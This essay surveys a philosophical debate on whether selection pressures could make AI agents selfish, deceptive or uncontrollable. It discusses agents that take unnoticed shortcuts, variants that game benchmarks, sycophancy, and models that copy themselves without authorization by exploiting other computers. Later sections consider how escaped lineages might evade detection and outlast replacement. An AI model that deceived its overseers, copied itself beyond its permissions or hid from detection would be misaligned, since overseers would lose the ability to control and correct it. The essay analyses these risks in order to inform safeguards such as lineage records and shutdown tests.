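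In one of his examples, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and can also break the law, so it will do better whenever that helps and nobody notices. He also compares an AI system that is easy to switch off with one that many daily operations depend on. The second is more likely to still be running in a few years, even if nobody designed it to last.

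Rivals then imitate whatever succeeds. Hendrycks counts both this imitation and the reuse of training data and network designs as inheritance, because selection only requires that later systems resemble earlier ones.

Hendrycks thinks competition has already begun to wear away safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The neural networks that replaced such programs perform better, but their developers understand them less well. But developers may have switched simply because neural networks worked and nobody knew how to make an equally capable system that people could inspect.

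### The domestication reply

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets the broad definition, which includes selection by human breeders. But his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from the wild, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce.

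Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave. In many breeds, people killed aggressive dogs or didn't breed from them, and the breeds became meek. Boudry and Friederich think the key factor is who controls reproduction. Companies decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and they have reasons to get rid of any that seem deceitful or power-hungry. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that this makes AI safe. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

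Hendrycks had anticipated this objection in an appendix. He argues that people who choose between AI systems often have little freedom because they have to stay competitive. A company that removes selfish traits from its agents may lose to one that doesn't. And once other systems depend on an agent, it may be too late to replace it. In his view, a manager who picks the more competitive agent is carrying out natural selection.

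Boudry and Friederich reply that competition sometimes makes a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

How well these examples carry over depends on whether customers and regulators can detect unsafe behaviour. Suppose an agent variant gains two extra copies each time it takes a shortcut, but loses 30 if an inspector notices. If inspectors notice one shortcut in ten, the variant loses an average of one copy per shortcut and declines. If they notice one in twenty, it gains half a copy and spreads. A carelessly fixed bug may go unnoticed for years, unlike a plane crash, which is almost impossible to hide.

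Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has more ways to fail than a nuclear reactor and that engineers understand it less well. But they argue that breeders have always worked with organisms they didn't understand. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous, but it didn't make the potatoes selfish. Selection in the token market likewise made agents inaccurate, but they showed no sign of seeking power. The comparison with domestication is therefore a better reply to Hendrycks's prediction of selfish agents than to the more general worry that selection will produce something nobody wanted.

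### Many breeders

In an April 2026 paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry shifted the argument to who controls AI reproduction. They agree that breeding by humans differs from selection in an open environment, but they doubt that AI will stay under breeders' control. Anyone can copy and modify a model once its developer has published the weights, and agent templates are even easier to change. They say this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", in a passage that Boudry quotes.

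They add that selection continues after release. A developer may choose the most docile model, but a social media platform may then favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour versions that get past filters.

Boudry answers that people who breed AI systems are still breeders even if thousands of them work separately, just as dogs and medieval crops were bred without a central authority. He also argues that breeders' different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish, because the breeders select for different traits. If someone breeds an AI system to be addictive, Boudry blames that person's motives, and he compares the case to tobacco companies and cigarettes.

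Different tastes cancel out only for traits that people disagree about. Ten platforms might want ten different personalities from their agents and still all copy the ones that bring users back most often. All ten would then be selecting for agents that hold users' attention. Boudry is right that this wouldn't be blind selection, but it could still change the whole population in a way that no single platform could reverse, which is what worries Müller's group.

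### Does selection for intelligence weaken control?

Müller and colleagues also think the comparison with farm animals is misleading. Farmers selected cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait made them harder to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people control other species largely because people are more intelligent. Selecting for intelligence would therefore reduce the advantage that lets people stay in control.

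Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. For decades, programmers have selected chess programs for strength, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance doesn't come automatically with intelligence, and that either someone would have to program it or thousands of generations of blind selection would have to produce it.

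In terms of Lande's equation, the two sides disagree about the inherited covariance between ability and resistance to control. The chess example suggests that it can be zero. But a chess program only chooses moves, so getting better at chess doesn't let it do anything new outside the game. An agent that writes software and uses a company's accounts can do more as it improves, including things its owner would want to prevent. Such an agent is therefore a better test than chess, though becoming more able to evade control would not show that it tends to do so.

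Müller and colleagues think AI could be dangerous before it reaches human-level intelligence; a virus, for example, has no intelligence and can still do great harm. They argue that the more important threshold may be the point at which AI systems are complex enough to evolve further complexity by themselves.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine as a test case

Both sides discuss the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. At each step, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on benchmarks. The changes can also make the agents better at making further changes.

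Müller and colleagues see the system as a step towards an ecosystem, because it is open-ended and improves its own ability to produce new variants. Boudry sees it as ordinary breeding. Success on two benchmarks largely determines which agents become parents, and people chose both. SWE-bench consists of real bugs to fix, and Polyglot is a set of coding exercises. As in other breeding programs, some variants raised their scores without doing what the benchmark's designers intended.

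| | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | Skill files shared online |
|---|---|---|---|
| How variants arise | Copying errors | A language model rewrites an agent's code | Agents and users edit the files |
| What determines which ones multiply | Success at self-copying | Largely benchmark scores | Downloads by people and agents |
| Who can change this | The person running the simulation | The researchers running the system | No single person |

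Boudry describes the current system better, since the researchers can stop it, replace the benchmarks or delete the archive. But Müller's group is making a claim about where such systems are heading, and the table gives it some support. Methods that researchers develop under controlled conditions could also run where nobody controls which variants multiply, and an agent that has become good at rewriting itself keeps that ability when someone moves it.

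### What counts as selfish

The philosophical dispute is partly about the word "selfish". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it the opposite of selfish. It warns instead of sycophancy, in which a system tells users what they want to hear. It links sycophantic systems to cases in which people became more convinced of their delusions, and to some suicides.

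Hendrycks also expects sycophancy. He notes that an agent that merely seems useful can spread as well as one that is useful, and that people who reward answers they believe to be true will sometimes reward false ones. Sycophancy is selfish by his definition because it helps the agent spread at the user's expense. The two accounts predict the same behaviour but classify it differently.

Boudry objects to this broad use of the word. He points out that one could say a poodle's genes manipulate people into breeding more poodles, but that it is simpler to say people like fluffy dogs. Müller and colleagues had made a similar point about cannabis plants that growers bred for a stronger drug, asking who was controlling whom. Whether or not this counts as manipulation, the cannabis example shows that breeders can get exactly the trait they selected for and still be worse off.

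The more substantial disagreement is about agents that resist control. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish AI system could hide its aims to avoid being weeded out. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. A Darwinian explanation would need many generations of slightly more selfish systems, without developers selecting against them at any stage.

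Ofria's halting organisms may weaken part of this objection, because they passed his test without having any aims to hide. Something that works like deception can therefore evolve without earlier selfishness. But Avida rewarded fast copying, and it is unclear how often AI systems gain more copies by behaving worse after release.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, says language models currently gain nothing from deception. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver's genes, but a language model's future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. When a model produces a lie or a threat, he thinks it is continuing the kind of story found in its training text. Developers who notice such behaviour also train against it in later versions, so it reduces fitness.

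This describes how people use models today, and it would no longer hold if companies copied the agents that won contests like the bidding contests. Training against deception also lowers the fitness only of deception that somebody notices, and in Harris's model the deception that spreads is undetected.

Boudry also distinguishes an animal's goals, which are lasting drives tied to its own survival, from a program's goals, which are narrow targets that somebody gave it. *Instrumental succession* similarly traces human motives to the evolutionary goal of reproduction, which engineered systems lack. A reader of Boudry's post replied that agents now pursue goals for increasingly long periods. But Müller's argument doesn't depend on goals. The 45-instruction parasite in Tierra had none, and Boudry himself says that a virus can cause havoc without wanting to.

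### Precaution and measurable thresholds

Boudry published a shortened version of his argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026. They invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that if the range of expert opinion includes the possible collapse of society, governments should prepare for the worst outcome in that range rather than wait for certainty.

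Boudry replies that this principle does not account for the harm of giving up a technology's benefits. His examples include opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels, and the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over rare blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He also questions whether machine learning experts are the right people to judge whether AI systems will have drives.

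They also disagree about how much it matters that tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically in one task in a million, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a failure. After release, a million tasks a day would produce about one failure daily. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged only what they could see. But a fault in one dog can spread only when that dog breeds, whereas every copy of a model has the same fault from the start.

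Müller's group and Boudry are closer on policy. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of Müller's co-authors works, reports that the group wants "absolute and complete" central human control over AI reproduction. Boudry also supports banning the release of self-replicating agents, though he thinks the danger is further away.

A ban requires some way to tell which systems it covers, and Rana and Singh try to provide one. They propose assessing five properties:

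1. whether the system can create new instances by itself
2. whether prompts, memories, tools or other material persist and pass to later instances
3. whether something varies that material, such as rewriting or further training
4. whether rewards, market success or other pressures favour some variants
5. whether the agents can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud account

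The overnight bug-fixing system would have all five if its agents could run commands on the company's servers. Many useful systems would too, so the list is a better reason to examine a system closely than to ban it.

Rana and Singh would then make release depend on fixed requirements. An agent could not rent its own cloud servers or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and the developer would have to run shutdown tests specified in advance. Developers of high-impact systems would also keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools and model changes. Rana and Singh argue that existing rules, which concentrate on intended use, capability and oversight, could fail to catch when a single system becomes an evolving population.

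Their letter doesn't say how much inheritance or variation is too much. Lineage records could help answer that. If the bug-fixing company knew how many copies each variant left and measured how carefully each one worked, it could calculate the covariance in the Price equation and find out whether its selection favoured carelessness.

### Why self-copying is not yet evolution

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite tests in which current AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and in which models made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They write that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

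Selection cannot act on a thousand identical copies of a model, just as it cannot act on the tree of identical subagents, because the copies do not differ. They could begin to evolve if each copy took a notes file with it and edited the file as it went. Copies whose notes described better ways to find computing power would leave more successors. The lineage would also need at least one working successor per copy on average, or it would die out before selection had much time to act.

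If such a lineage did survive, it would start from a system that people had trained to be helpful. One reader of Boudry's post illustrates this with feral dogs, which still wag their tails and would rather lick people than bite them. Domestication can also leave an organism poorly equipped for the wild, but *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have escaped human care, notes that many establish themselves anyway, so domestication doesn't always last. Early docility would give people time to respond, but mutations or edits that made copies harder to remove could still spread during that time.

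### How AI agents differ from digital organisms

Tierra's organisms made copying errors, whereas computers copy a model's weights with practically none. Boudry and Friederich therefore question whether copying alone would supply enough variation. For weights it probably wouldn't, which makes evolution less likely. The doubt doesn't apply to notes, prompts and skill files, which agents rewrite all the time. Exact copying can even help a harmful variant spread, because copying errors don't limit how long and complicated it can be.

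Agents can also borrow material from unrelated lineages. Boudry and Friederich think such borrowing weakens natural selection because it tangles the lines of descent. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to the way bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other kinds of bacteria, without waiting for the right mutation. The bacterial case suggests that sharing moves selection to smaller units, such as a useful skill file, which can spread through many lineages even if no lineage of whole agents lasts long.

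A language model that edits its notes usually has some idea of what the edit will do. Such directed change makes evolution faster and probably reduces the number of offspring needed to find an exploit. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* warns that as systems improve, they may also get better at improving themselves, which would make flawed evaluation harder to correct in time.

Boudry and Friederich reach a more reassuring conclusion because they think a highly intelligent AI system would plan its own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. But foreseeing what an edit will do doesn't give a system control over which edits spread, so even a population of skilled planners could compete in ways that none of them would have chosen. In the token market, Claude wrote all the new prompts, but the payment rule determined which ones spread. Boudry and Friederich themselves consider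 guiding selection more important than guiding variation.

Size and expense limit how fast escaped models could multiply and evolve. Tierra's ancestor program fits into 50 bytes, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending that model over a connection takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, or 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and the copy then needs expensive chips to run. Hintze estimates that training a new model costs far more than copying an old one.

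A lineage of agent templates avoids most of these costs because the template is a small text file and its agents can use a model that a company already runs. This leaves the agents vulnerable to the company closing the account.

**Detection.** Tierra had a reaper that removed old and faulty programs, but no one hunted for parasites. An escaped model would use a lot of electricity and computing power, which the owners of the machines might notice. A commenter on Boudry's blog grants that some stray AI systems might steal processor time unnoticed, but expects them to constantly battle the security industry. Removing the copies that are detected would also favour those that hide better.

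Detection is much less effective against selection inside a company, because the subagents that carry file B run on the company's own servers with its permission. They look like any other subagents unless someone checks the quality of their work.

A developer can replace a faulty model for all its users within days, which no one can do with a species of bacteria. This favours human control if developers notice the fault and can reach the copies, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Notes and templates can also remain in use after the model that wrote them is replaced. In the earlier worked example, if each round took one night and the company reviewed its notes only when a new model came out every three months, file B would have taken over long before the first review.

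Computer viruses and worms have done a lot of damage since the 1980s but have never taken over the internet. They are the main precedent for the arms race Boudry expects, in which he thinks defenders will need help from well-behaved AI systems.

Malware is good evidence that defenders can cope with self-copying programs, but weaker evidence about programs that evolve. Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because the viruses reproduce without any source of variation. Even a virus that disguises its code still behaves as its author programmed it to, and people write most of the improvements. An agent that could revise its methods after each failure would be harder to defend against than most malware has been.

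Boudry also argues from biology that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That is true of the species alive today, but they don't include any that parasites wiped out. In Stringmol, parasites destroyed most populations. Boudry mentions one exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction, but says those animals were no match for humans, whereas feral AI systems would face domesticated ones. The protection this gives depends on how capable the domesticated systems are and whether their breeders have kept them reliable.
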